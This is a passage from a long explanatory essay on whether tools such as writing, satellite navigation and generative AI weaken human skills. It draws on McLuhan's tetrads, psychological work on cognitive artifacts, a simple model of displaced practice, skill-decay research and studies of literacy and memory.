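Some of McLuhan's followers expected later media to repair the damage. Paul Levinson, an American media scholar, argued in *Digital McLuhan* (1999) that people keep choosing media that bring back what earlier media had cut off. The telephone, for example, restored the human voice that the telegraph had dropped. He thought online writing lets readers answer back, which they cannot do with a book. Robert K. Logan, a physicist who had worked with McLuhan in Toronto, was similarly hopeful in *Understanding New Media* (2010), because online communication runs both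 ways and turns an audience into participants.

If Levinson is right, an amputation is temporary. But his examples are about what messages contain, not about people's skills. The telephone put the voice back into messages sent over a wire, but it didn't help someone whose letters had got worse from lack of practice.

### Four tetrads for generative AI

Storey, Russo and colleagues (2024), software engineering researchers, wrote *A Disruptive Research Playbook for Studying Disruptive Innovations* to help others in their field choose better questions about new technology. They applied McLuhan's four questions to programmers who write code with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. They brainstormed the answers and called the resulting tetrad, which the later ones cite, one possible version.

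They expected LLMs to enhance coding speed, testing and documentation. They thought LLMs might make obsolete the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, much of programmers' searching, manually written documentation and even some of the demand for teaching people to code. Programmers who trusted LLM-generated code without taking time to understand it might become less skilled.

Storey and colleagues then turned these answers into research questions and proposed a method for studying each. To study whether LLMs make some coding skills obsolete, for example, they suggested interviews and surveys. These would show which skills programmers think they no longer need, but finding out which skills they had lost would require testing them without an LLM.

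In *Get on the Train or be Left on the Station*, Trinkenreich, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) asked how LLMs affect software engineering researchers. Ten researchers speculated at a symposium and recorded their answers in a table. Its layout, including the stages of research, came from a chatbot that Storey's group had built for the playbook. The researchers thought LLMs would enhance speed and creativity and make tedious work obsolete, such as reviewing literature and labelling interview transcripts by hand. If researchers took their use of LLMs too far, they expected "lower skills of researchers" and a "creativity echo chamber" that returns familiar ideas.

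Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues (2025) relied more on published work in *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products*. After a two-day workshop in Norway in June 2025, they carried out quick literature reviews and drew up four tetrads. Two cover AI that helps to write software, either as a "copilot" that responds to a programmer's requests or as a "teammate" that has its own "thread of control" and decides what to do and when. The other two cover AI inside finished products and barely touch on skill.

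The group's search for work on copilots found 374 publications. The language model Qwen3 selected 147 of these from their titles, abstracts and keywords, and the researchers kept 47 after reading them. Only 15 discussed the effects on software development at any length. The group listed the learning of new skills among the things copilots enhance, manual debugging among the things they make obsolete, and the programmer's own understanding under reversal. They thought that with AI teammates, manual coding itself becomes obsolete and people may gradually lose essential programming skills.

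*Updating McLuhan* (Barrientos-Báez, Barceló-Sánchez and Caldevilla-Domínguez, 2026) applies McLuhan's theory to generative AI in general. The scholars, from the Complutense University of Madrid, compared his books with recent writing on the mind, society and art, but collected no data on skills. They thought AI enhances the ability to synthesise and analyse information, and makes manual research, memorisation, and basic composition and drawing obsolete. They wrote that overuse leads to dependency, conformism and "cognitive atrophy".

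One of the three works they cite for that last entry is Carr's *The Shallows*. It came out twelve years before ChatGPT, so it may give reason to suspect that chatbots weaken thinking, but it cannot show that they do.

| Tetrad | Enhanced | Made obsolete | Retrieved | Reverses into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues: LLMs that write code | Speed, tests, documentation | Stack Overflow, searching, manual documentation, some teaching of coding | Explaining solutions in ordinary language | Programmers who understand less, code with more bugs |
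| Trinkenreich and colleagues: LLMs in research | Speed, creativity | Manual and tedious tasks | Informal "coffee house" discussion | Less skilled researchers, predictable ideas |
| Amalfitano and colleagues: copilots | Coding, testing, learning of skills | Manual debugging, searching for code, manual documentation | Formal proofs that code works, quick prototypes | Less understanding, unclear responsibility |
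| Amalfitano and colleagues: teammates | Automation, speed, debugging skills | Manual coding, traditional code editors | Clear writing, software design | Loss of programming skills |
| Barrientos-Báez and colleagues: generative AI | Synthesis, analysis, speed of ideas | Manual research, memorisation, basic composition and drawing | Dialogue, taste for imperfect human work | Dependency, atrophy, conformism |

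### Agreements, conflicts and predictions

All five rows include predictions that people will work faster, and that they will understand less or lose skill if they lean on the tool too heavily. The groups did not reach these predictions independently. Storey is a co-author of the paper by Trinkenreich and colleagues. Amalfitano and colleagues included the playbook among the 15 main works in their copilot review. It is their only source for saying that copilots reduce the need for code searches and manual documentation, and one of only two for the loss of understanding, even though it reports guesses from a brainstorming session. Barrientos-Báez and colleagues also cite the playbook.

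The groups disagree about writing. Amalfitano and colleagues think AI teammates bring back linguistic skill, because people have to describe exactly what they want the software to do. Barrientos-Báez and colleagues count basic composition among the skills AI makes obsolete. Both could be right for a while, if the people who now write careful instructions learned to write before they had chatbots.

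Trinkenreich and colleagues list creativity as enhanced but also warn of an echo chamber. An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) suggests how both could happen. Writers who received story ideas from an LLM produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues more broadly that LLMs narrow the range of language, perspective and reasoning. This would be a loss for society, but it could happen without any single writer losing a skill.

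Predictions that something will become obsolete are the easiest to check, and the playbook's prediction about Stack Overflow has held up well. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. But the decline had begun before the playbook came out, so the prediction partly described what was already happening.

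The reversals are as hard to refute as McLuhan's own, because they apply only to overuse and nobody says how much use is too much. Listing the loss of a skill under obsolescence would imply that ordinary use is enough to cause it, which would be easier to refute. Only Barrientos-Báez and colleagues come close to doing this, with an entry on the weakening of deep reading.

Amalfitano and colleagues end with ten predictions for 2030 that could be proved wrong. They expect AI to write 70 per cent of routine code without a human keystroke, and programmers to spend less than a fifth of their time writing code from scratch. The second prediction looks cautious at the leading AI companies, where models already write most of the code. But the group brainstormed the numbers with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and the tetrads give no reason to expect 70 per cent rather than 40.

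None of the ten predictions is about what programmers will be able to do without AI, so all of them could come true whether or not anyone loses a skill. A useful prediction might be that programmers who have used copilots for three years will find fewer planted bugs by hand than equally experienced programmers who have not.

### Gardner and Gow

In *Marshall McLuhan*, the psychologist Howard Gardner (2025) asks readers to imagine an AI that does everything as well as the most talented people, and considers three ways to respond. People who hand everything over will probably lose some abilities, or fail to pass them on to later generations, though new ones may emerge. People who refuse AI will keep the old abilities, but their minds will stay "mired in the 20th century". Others will decide case by case, perhaps letting AI do their taxes but writing letters to their children themselves. Gardner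 thinks this last group can have the best of both worlds if they choose thoughtfully, just as people who own books can still learn poems by heart, but he admits that they may also "fall between two stools".

Gordon Gow offers a more hopeful reading in *6 ways AI can partner with us in creative inquiry*, an essay from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Science 2.0 republished it as *Marshall McLuhan Hated TV But He Might Like AI* (2025), although Gow never says that McLuhan would have liked AI. Gow builds on McLuhan's remark that automation "ends subjects in the world of learning". Kuhns records that McLuhan continued, "It does not end the world of learning."

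Gow concludes that as machines cross the boundaries between subjects, people will need the liberal arts more. He recommends six practices, including judging the quality of AI-assisted work and recognising when a problem needs slow human thought. One of his examples is Jason Allen, who reportedly spent more than 80 hours writing over 600 prompts for an image that won an art competition in 2022.

McLuhan's hopes for automation have not held up well so far, according to *Intention Is All You Need* (2024). He expected programmable machines to bring back the flexibility of handicraft, because a program, unlike a factory line, can be changed endlessly. The paper finds that AI instead makes people's work more alike. It prefers the account of the American critic Neil Postman, who built on McLuhan but was gloomier about electric media.

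Gardner and Gow are closer than they first appear, since Gow ends by warning readers that they may become like Narcissus and let their tools shape them without noticing. They differ over what protects a person. For Gardner, much depends on which tasks people keep for themselves, while Gow stresses how consciously they use the tool. Someone who knowingly hands over all her writing would be at risk on Gardner's account and fairly safe on Gow's. Gow is nearer to McLuhan, who cared about awareness, but Gardner is more likely to be right about skills, because knowing that she no longer practises will not maintain her ability to write.

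### Is AI an extension at all?

McLuhan would have considered AI an extension of human beings. He wrote that once technology could simulate consciousness, knowing would be "collectively and corporately extended to the whole of human society". But he had no separate category for a machine that starts acting on its own, unlike a wheel, which moves only when someone pushes it.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best argument for extension. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so they argued that it is part of his mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A resource that is always available, is easy to reach and does the job of an inner mental process may count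 as part of the user's thinking, whether or not it understands anything.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that relying on an object does not make it part of the mind. Otto's notebook is also only loosely comparable to a chatbot, because Otto trusts the notebook as something he wrote, whereas a chatbot's answer is usually new to the person who asked. She will sometimes accept mistakes if she doesn't check the answer, and if she does check it, she is not using it like her own memory.

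*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* adds that users are often better placed than institutions to provide evidence of whether a chatbot extends their thinking or makes them dependent. This is doubtful for skills, because a tool feels more helpful to someone whose own ability has declined.

McLuhan's reading of Narcissus, who took his own reflection for somebody else, offers another argument for seeing AI as an extension of people. Language models learn from what people have written, so a person who treats one as a companion may be mistaking a reflection of humanity for somebody else. The comparison is limited, however, because the reflection only copied Narcissus, while a language model can do things its user is not doing.

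*Material for Thought* (2026) treats generative AI as an artist's medium, like clay or paint. Unlike clay, which stays where the potter leaves it, AI "actively drifts toward resolution", meaning it keeps pushing the work towards a finished state. The person sets the conditions and the AI produces possibilities within them. Cheriti's *McLuhan Today* also calls AI an "active, generative medium". This view explains why the same system might push very different users in the same direction, and it keeps a person in charge. It fits less well when a student asks for an essay and hands it in than when an artist rejects forty images before keeping one.

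*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosopher Don Ihde to argue that voice AI is not an extension. People look through glasses without noticing them, but they deal with some technologies as if with another being. The paper puts voice assistants in the second group because a person speaks with them, "not through" them. With a keyboard, users enter their own words, whereas an AI system can turn a vague request into finished text that they then have to read and judge.

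*Generativism* (2026) bases a theory of learning on a similar idea. It calls AI a "cognitive partner" and holds that learning emerges from the interaction between person and machine. That may describe a good session with a chatbot, but a school that adopted the theory would have little reason to test pupils without AI, and so could easily miss skills they had never learned.

AI can also do a task in the user's place. Amalfitano and colleagues describe an agent that compares prices, chooses a product and pays for it, so the user does little more than say what they want. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) calls this kind of replacement a prosthesis, and contrasts it with an orthesis, which supports an activity that the user still directs, as a brace supports a leg. It adds "auxesis", a great increase in output, which becomes dangerous when people produce more than they can check.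 The same chatbot could be any of these, depending on what its user asks it to do. These distinctions don't fit McLuhan's theory, because he discounted how people use a medium.

A person's loss of skill probably depends less on what the technology is called than on how much of the task she still does. A driver with a navigator still steers and watches the road, while a passenger in a taxi does neither. A manager who hires a translator has not extended her French, but it will fade anyway if she stops speaking it. By that reasoning, AI agents should displace more practice than ordinary tools do. But unlike a wheel, a conversational system can also ask people questions, explain a mistake or hold back an answer until they have tried, as a teacher would.

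## Does a tool amplify a skill, or change the task?

A tool usually changes the task. A shopper who writes a list and reads it in the shop is writing and reading instead of remembering. The better result comes from the person and the tool together, so it is little evidence of what she could do alone. Her unaided skill depends mostly on how much she still practises it when using the tool. Psychologists reached this view by debating whether to call tools "amplifiers".

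### Bruner's cultural amplifiers

The American psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote in *Studies in Cognitive Growth* (1966) that children develop by taking in their culture's ways of acting, imagining and using symbols, which "amplify" their powers. He thought that a mind's growth depended on which amplifiers a culture supplied and on what life there demanded of people. The book came out two years after McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, and its amplifiers resemble McLuhan's extensions without the amputation. Bruner held that a tool works only if its user develops "an appropriate internal counterpart", meaning a skill that matches it.

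In 1971 Bruner and his colleague Michael Cole gave mathematics as an example of an amplifier that is not an object. They said that people who never learn it suffer from "functional incompetence" in a society that depends on it.

Cole later changed his mind. Cole and Griffin explain in *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered* (1980) that an anthropologist had sent Cole a dissertation on travelling entertainers in Pakistan, organised around the idea of "cultural amplifiers". Cole admired the fieldwork, but the term made him uneasy.

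### The pencil, the bow and the rifle

In electronics, an amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its shape. A weak 60-hertz tone comes out as a strong 60-hertz tone, and any other change is a fault. If tools amplified minds in this sense, a person with a pencil would do the same thing she does without one, only better.

Cole and Griffin asked readers to imagine a sixth-grader with a pencil and a university student without one, both trying to remember a long list of words. The child wins easily because she writes the words down and reads them back, but her memory is no stronger than before. The pencil, they wrote, "restructured the activity so that some index of productivity was larger".

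They borrowed this way of thinking from the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria. Luria liked to use breathing as an example. If the diaphragm stops working, the muscles between the ribs take over, and oxygen still reaches the blood. In the same way, the child with the pencil still produces the list, but her hand and eye do much of what her memory would have done.

"Amplify" is still a fair word for the result, and the anthropologist Stephen Levinson (not the media scholar Paul Levinson) keeps it in *On Cognitive Artifacts*. But his account of how tools help is close to Cole and Griffin's. Someone who multiplies with a slide rule is adding logarithms, which is a different and easier task. On Rossel Island in the Pacific, where builders traditionally used no measures, Levinson watched men carry timbers, some weighing more than 300 kilograms, down a mountain and chop them to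 fit on top of the house. A tape measure would save them a lot of effort by letting them read off a number, but it wouldn't sharpen their eye for length.

Cole and Griffin illustrated the point about unaided skill by comparing hunters with bows to hunters with rifles. If both groups are equally good at finding deer, the group with rifles will shoot more. But nobody would say that the riflemen are better at killing deer without weapons, because the ability lies "jointly in the tool and the user".

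They aimed this at psychologists, including Cole himself, who had expected reading and writing to produce a lasting general mental ability, and had tested people from literate and non-literate cultures without giving them the tools of literacy. An experiment they took from the psychologists Ward and Jenkins (1965) suggests that the tool has to be present. People had to judge whether seeding clouds caused rain. Fewer than one in five judged correctly when they saw the evidence one case at a time, but almost everyone did when they saw it in a two-by-two table.

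If using a tool adds little general mental power, relying on one probably takes little away. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue this about chatbots, and Pinker made a similar point in answering Carr. Cash and Kelly's team separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They cite research showing that programmes meant to train the basic abilities mostly improve performance only on the trained exercise. So they expect people who hand work to AI to lose the particular skills they hand over, and perhaps not much more. This is reasonable but not certain, since an ability that is hard to raise could still be easy to lower. They leave open what years of reliance would do, especially if it began in early childhood.

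Testing people without their tools is still right for some purposes. It is an unfair measure of what literacy does for people who always have a pen, but a good measure of what a hunter can do when his rifle jams. Cole and Griffin also noticed that a bow hunter might learn to get closer to her prey undetected. A rifleman can shoot from further away, so he has less reason to learn to stalk and gets less practice at it, though he may be as good as ever at the rest of hunting.

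### Hutchins's side effect

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied how crews navigate ships, turned this into a general rule in an encyclopedia entry, *Cognitive Artifacts* (1999). He used the term for objects people make to help them think, such as a calendar or a string round the finger. He agreed that these do not directly amplify anyone's abilities, but said that, as a side effect, the skills people often use with an artifact tend to become highly developed, and "those that are displaced by artifact use may atrophy".

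This keeps McLuhan's trade-off, but the skills that weaken are those the activity no longer uses, which may not include the faculty the tool extends. There could be several such skills or none.

Hutchins gives the example of airline pilots, who need to know when they are more than five knots away from their target speed. They can tell by looking at the speed indicator in a particular way, without subtracting. On Hutchins's account, they should become very good at reading the dial, and their subtraction should suffer only if they seldom subtract elsewhere, which seems unlikely. He wrote "may atrophy", and the entry gives no evidence that anyone's skill did. But researchers can test the idea by listing the parts of a task before and after a tool arrives and predicting which ones people will get worse at.

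The education researcher Roy Pea made a similar argument about computers in *Beyond Amplification* (1985). He proposed seeing the computer as a reorganiser of thinking, where most people saw an amplifier, because it shapes people "by changing, not just amplifying, what we do". He concluded that schools would have to decide which abilities they valued. A mathematics teacher who thinks software amplifies will expect the same lessons to go faster, while one who thinks it reorganises has to ask which steps her pupils no longer do and whether she minds.

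### Complementary and competitive tools

In a 2016 *Nautilus* essay, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorted tools by what people can do after they put them down. He called the abacus, the slide rule and the map complementary. With enough practice, he wrote, an expert can use a mental model instead of the abacus, and cartographers memorise maps. He called the calculator, satellite navigation and machine learning competitive because they help people achieve more, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

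That phrase covers failing to learn a skill but not losing one, so it describes less damage than readers may assume. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, widened the definition to "no better (and possibly worse)". For example, using a calculator could leave a child no better at arithmetic and make an accountant worse at it.

Danaher also thinks Krakauer's two categories are too simple, and suspects that tools fall on a spectrum. He compares the abacus to training wheels, which a learner eventually takes off. He has no plans to give up his notepad and pen, however, because he thinks much better with them. But they do not do his thinking for him, so they are not competitive either.

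The more serious problem is that the same tool can be complementary or competitive, depending on how a person uses it. Most people who check a map at a junction do not memorise it as a cartographer would. A driver who studies the route at home and then drives from memory gets plenty of practice at finding her way. If her passenger reads out each turn from the same map, she gets hardly more practice than she would with a satnav. Cash and colleagues describe a similar range for a student with a mathematics problem, who can have an AI submit the answer, read through its solution, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. The chatbot would probably be competitive if he has it submit the answer and complementary if he only asks for a suggestion.

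Tools differ in which uses they make easy. To get an answer from an abacus, a person has to move the beads through the steps of the sum. A calculator hides the steps, as Danaher points out, so a person can use one for years without learning them. A calculator user who wants to keep practising still can, but has to do so deliberately.

Danaher also questions whether competitive tools are bad at all. Someone with a to-do list writes and checks the list instead of searching her memory, and she may put the effort she saves to better use. The novelist R. Scott Bakker argued that Krakauer's distinction cannot show which tools are harmful, because all tools involve trade-offs and nobody knows what people will need to do once AI is everywhere. Danaher partly agrees but warns against assuming that AI will turn out well because writing did. If machines become better than people at every kind of thinking,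 there may be no better use for the effort people save.

### Is a skill lost if the tool is always there?

Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook rests on the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. The principle holds that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. Applied to skills, it supports a bold reply to Krakauer, that a driver who always has a navigator has not lost her sense of direction, because the navigator is now part of it.

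Clark has since defended this kind of reply for generative AI. A column in the British online magazine UnHerd quotes and criticises his 2025 article on the subject. In that article, Clark writes that evidence of weaker unaided thinking may show "the careful husbanding of our own on-board cognitive capital" rather than loss, as people stop putting mental effort into things their devices do well.

The reply works only for tools that people can depend on. *Enacting Media* lists the usual conditions as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. A navigator meets them on most days, but a chatbot that is sometimes confidently wrong meets them less well. Clark worries about power cuts and cyberattacks, according to New Scientist, though he regards handing over mental work as neither good nor bad in itself.

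The UnHerd column also objects that people value some abilities for their own sake. They enjoy a friend's quick wit, or are proud of knowing a poem by heart, and it doesn't matter that a phone could have found the poem. Danaher credits the philosopher Evan Selinger with a similar argument about messages of affection, which may lose their value if an app sends them on someone's behalf.

These arguments don't address whether the skill declines. Even if Clark is right, the driver still cannot get home when her phone dies, and Clark disagrees with Krakauer only about how much that matters. Stephen Levinson accepts that a person and a tool work as one system without accepting that the mind extends beyond the head, and he treats Clark's larger claim as irrelevant to how such systems work.

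### A model of displaced practice

A small model makes Hutchins's side effect easier to think about. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let S be a person's unaided skill, from 0 for someone who cannot do the task at all to 1 for perfect skill. Let p be her practice share, from 0 if she never practises to 1 if she practises at every opportunity. In each period, which here is a week, practice adds a·p·(1 − S) to her skill and forgetting removes d·S:

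change in S = a·p·(1 − S) − d·S

The number a sets how fast people learn, and d sets how fast they forget. The term (1 − S) means that a beginner gains more from an hour's practice than an expert does. Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

S = ap / (ap + d)

Suppose a is 0.10 and d is 0.02. With full practice, skill settles at 0.10 / 0.12, or 0.83. With one-fifth of the practice, it settles at 0.02 / 0.04, or 0.50, and with none it falls towards 0. The table shows six drivers over a year. The experienced drivers start at 0.83 and the new ones at 0.

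| Driver | Practice share | Skill after 52 weeks | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, always finds her own way | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Experienced, uses a navigator four times in five | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Experienced, always uses a navigator | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| New, always finds her own way | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| New, uses a navigator four times in five | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| New, always uses a navigator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

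These drivers learn nothing while the navigator is on, so every trip with it replaces practice. If an experienced driver gives up four-fifths of her practice, her skill eventually falls by 0.33, and if she gives up the rest, it falls by another 0.50. If real skills behave at all like this, occasional practice is worth much more than none. Experienced and new drivers who use a navigator four times in five both end up at 0.50, so in the model, losing a skill and never fully acquiring it lead to the same result.

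Using a tool can also be practice. Suppose a driver follows a navigator on every trip but watches the streets, and so learns half as much as she would by finding her own way. Her practice share is then 0.5, and her skill settles at 0.71. If she learns only a tenth as much, it settles at 0.33. If a tool taught her one and a half times as much as working alone, as a good tutor might, her skill would settle at 0.88, higher than she could reach by unaided practice.

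Krakauer's distinction then becomes a question of how much practice one use of a tool provides. The answer also depends on whether we compare users with their earlier selves or with people who learned without the tool, as it did for Dev, the new driver with a navigator in the first example. A new driver who learns half as much with the navigator still ends up far better than she started, so the navigator is not competitive by Krakauer's test, even though she ends up worse than a driver who learned without one.

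People may also use the time a tool saves to practise another skill. For example, a translator might spend all her practice time on translating and none on editing, and reach a translating skill of 0.83. If she then gives four-fifths of her translation to a machine and practises editing instead, her translating falls to 0.50 and her editing rises to 0.80. Her practice time is fixed, like McLuhan's 100 per cent of sensation, but her total skill can rise because she learns more from her first hours in a new skill than from further hours in one she has nearly mastered.

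The sum of the two scores means little, because her editing doesn't help a hospital that needs a translator. If she spends the saved hours watching television, she loses skill without gaining any. A study that tested only her translating would show the same fall to 0.50 whether she spent those hours editing or watching television.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

The model's learning rate, a, is a guess, and it affects the long-run skill level, which depends on the ratio of d to a. If the drivers learned twice as fast, those who practised one-fifth of the time would settle at 0.67 instead of 0.50. The forgetting rate, d, is easier to check because researchers have studied unused skills for more than a century. With d at 0.02 a week, a person who stops practising loses half her skill in about 34 weeks.

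This is close to the best recent estimate, at least for physical skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using such a skill lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. Those figures correspond to a weekly d of about 0.024 and 0.012. The analysis fitted straight lines, though, so the whole gain in accuracy would be gone after 13 months, while in the model about a third would be left.

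Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much people's scores vary. The 2025 analysis left out skills with no physical part, so d could well be higher for writing or programming than that analysis implies.

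Their results also look less regular than the model. Skill loss was negligible on the day of training and well over one standard deviation after more than a year, but it did not grow steadily in between. It was about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks and only 0.65 after one to three months. The studies at each interval used different people and different tasks, so the smaller loss does not mean that skills came back. But the loss after one to two weeks is far larger than in the model, whose drivers forget only 4 per cent in two weeks.

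The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, repeated the 1998 work with movement skills only and found smaller losses in the first weeks. Several of the older experiments had asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, which few people have any reason to remember. Laboratory studies produced 88 per cent of the 1998 results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results relevant to training at work, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long people had gone without using the skill. These differences suggest that a single forgetting rate doesn't fit every skill.

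The model also leaves out relearning. Tatel notes that even the earliest studies found that people regain a lost skill in far fewer attempts than they needed to learn it. In the model, a lapsed expert who has fallen to 0.10 improves no faster than a beginner at 0.10. It therefore exaggerates the harm of atrophy for people who have a few days to get back into practice. New drivers who have only followed a navigator have no old skill to recover, so the model may be about right for them.

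Relearning also makes the measurements harder to trust. Many researchers average several attempts after the break, and people have already begun to recover by the later ones. Tatel found that 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results showed people performing better after the break than before it, including 122 where the break had lasted more than a week. Losses on the first attempt, which is the one that counts when someone has to give CPR, are therefore probably larger than the published averages.

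In nearly all of these studies, people stopped doing the task, whereas a driver with a navigator still drives and a programmer with a chatbot still produces programs. Research on disuse can therefore suggest a value for d, but it cannot show how much practice people still get while using a tool. To learn that, researchers have to study people who use the tool and then test them without it.

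## Have writing and search engines weakened memory?

People who write something down, or expect to look it up again, are less likely to remember it. There is much less evidence that writing or search engines have weakened people's ability to remember things when they try. The oldest warning was about that ability, but most experiments have tested memory for particular facts.

### What Thamus predicted

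In Plato's *Phaedrus* (about 370 BC), Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that writing "will produce forgetfulness in the minds of those who learn to use it" (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), because they will rely on marks outside themselves and stop practising their memory. He adds that students will gain only the appearance of wisdom.

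Thamus blamed a lack of practice, as Rousseau did two thousand years later, so his argument doesn't depend on anything like McLuhan's numbing. "Forgetfulness" could mean not remembering a particular fact or becoming worse at memorizing in general. A woman who writes down a phone number may not know it the next morning, because she never learned it. If years of writing down numbers also make her worse at learning a poem, she has lost an ability. Thamus seems to have meant a loss of ability, since a lack of practice would cause that. His remark about the appearance of wisdom is a separate prediction, that readers will overestimate how much they know.

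### Singers who could not write

If writing weakens memory, people who cannot write should have better memories than people who can. In the 1930s Milman Parry, an American classicist, and his assistant Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom could not read. Parry wanted to know how anyone could have composed poems as long as Homer's without writing.

Lord published their answer in *The Singer of Tales* (1960). *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) reprints long passages of the book and compares the singers with language models. The singers could produce ten to twenty ten-syllable lines a minute, yet Lord concluded that they had not memorised the songs. They had learned many phrases that fitted the metre, which Parry called formulas, and a stock of standard scenes, and they used these to compose the song afresh each time.

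The singers often thought they were repeating songs exactly. One of them, Đemail Zogić, assured Parry that he sang a song "word for word, and line for line" as he had heard it, but recordings of the two versions show the same story told in different words. Parry also had Avdo Međedović, the most gifted of the singers, listen to a song of 2,294 lines that was new to him and then sing it himself. Međedović remembered the plot extraordinarily well, but he expanded the song to 6,313 lines instead of repeating the text.

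So literate people cannot have lost a power of exact recall that these singers never had. Exact recall may even depend on writing, because without a text nobody can easily check whether two performances match. The psychologist Ian Hunter argued in 1985 that people recall long passages word for word only where there is a text to learn from. The anthropologist Jack Goody thought that literate cultures care most about exact repetition. The usual counterexample is the Vedas, Hindu hymns that priests learn by ear, syllable by syllable, although India has had writing for much of the time that priests have been passing them down.

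Stephen Levinson's *On 'Technologies of the Intellect'* (2020) offers another counterexample, from Rossel Island. Men and boys there learn all-night operettas of up to 50,000 words in ten rehearsals. Children carry long messages to distant households word for word, and some six-year-olds can recite their ancestors back eleven generations. Most adults on Rossel can now read and write English, though they have little to read and few uses for writing. This suggests that learning the alphabet does not harm memory as long as people still need to memorise things, but the evidence comes from fieldwork observations rather than tests.

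Lord did think that writing had destroyed the tradition of oral song. Audiences who could read turned to books, and the songs died out first in the cities, where the first schools opened. He also believed that a singer who came to see a printed version as the correct one would start memorising it and lose the ability to compose. If he was right, writing encouraged learning by heart and displaced improvisation, which is nearly the opposite of what Thamus predicted.

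Levinson still suspects Thamus was partly right. He says islanders are often astonished at how little a visiting anthropologist can remember, and he thinks advanced literacy may erode trained long-term memory. But he adds, "I know of no science on the subject."

### The Vai of Liberia

People usually learn to read at school, so simply comparing readers with non-readers cannot separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. Researchers could separate them among the Vai people of Liberia, who have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. Those who knew it had learned it from friends and relatives and used it mostly for letters and accounts. Some Vai also learned Arabic by studying the Qur'an, others learned English at government schools, and many could not read at all.

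Cole and another psychologist, Sylvia Scribner, tested all these groups in the 1970s and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). As Levinson summarises them, the script did not in itself transform memory, classification or reasoning. Schooling in English made more difference, especially to how well people explained their answers.

Literacy on its own had narrow effects, which matched what people used each script for. Readers of the Vai script, who were used to writing to people elsewhere, explained a board game more clearly to someone who had never seen it. Students of the Qur'an were better at repeating, in order, a list that grew by one word each round, which is much how they had learned their verses. They had no advantage when they could recall the words in any order.

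The Qur'an students count against Thamus's claim that writing weakens memory, because they trained their memory with the help of a book. The readers of the Vai script are weaker evidence. Their memories seem to have been no worse than those of people who could not read, but they used the script for only a small part of their daily business, so it probably replaced little remembering. Scribner and Cole's results make it unlikely that learning to read and write damages memory by itself, but they don't show what a lifetime of looking everything up would do.

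### Does reading take space from faces?

Reading might also weaken other abilities by taking over part of the brain, even if people keep practising them. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for reading, so Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that reading "recycles" tissue that already does similar work, such as recognising objects. If the older function weakens as a result, there would be a literal trade-off between the two abilities.

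The best-known test is *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), in which Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 10 adults who could not read, 22 who had learned to read as adults and 31 who had gone to school as children. In readers, a patch of the brain called the visual word form area responded more to print and slightly less to faces.

Across all 63 people, the trend toward a weaker response to faces was too weak to rule out chance. It was clearer when the researchers compared the 10 illiterate Brazilians with 11 readers from the same social background. The spots that responded most strongly to faces responded just as strongly in good readers, and the decline appeared only in the tissue some distance around them. The researchers called the competition "modest", and it was most noticeable in people who had learned to read as children.

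Dehaene and colleagues did not test whether readers were worse at recognising faces, and left that question to future research. A weaker response in one patch of cortex could mean a weaker skill, or that a nearby patch does the same work. Levinson nevertheless described the word area as taking space from its neighbour as it grows, making people somewhat worse at recognising faces.

Later studies mostly found no such loss. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), Alexis Hervais-Adelman, Falk Huettig and colleagues scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, from people who could not read to skilled readers. The readers' areas for faces, houses and tools were neither smaller nor in a different place. The word area seemed to overlap its neighbours and still responded to other things. *The effect of literacy acquisition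 on cortical and subcortical networks*, which followed Hindi speakers as they learned to read, reports no direct evidence of a change in responses to faces, tools or houses. It did not find the stronger response to speech that Dehaene's group had reported, so some of the benefits of reading may also vary with the script.

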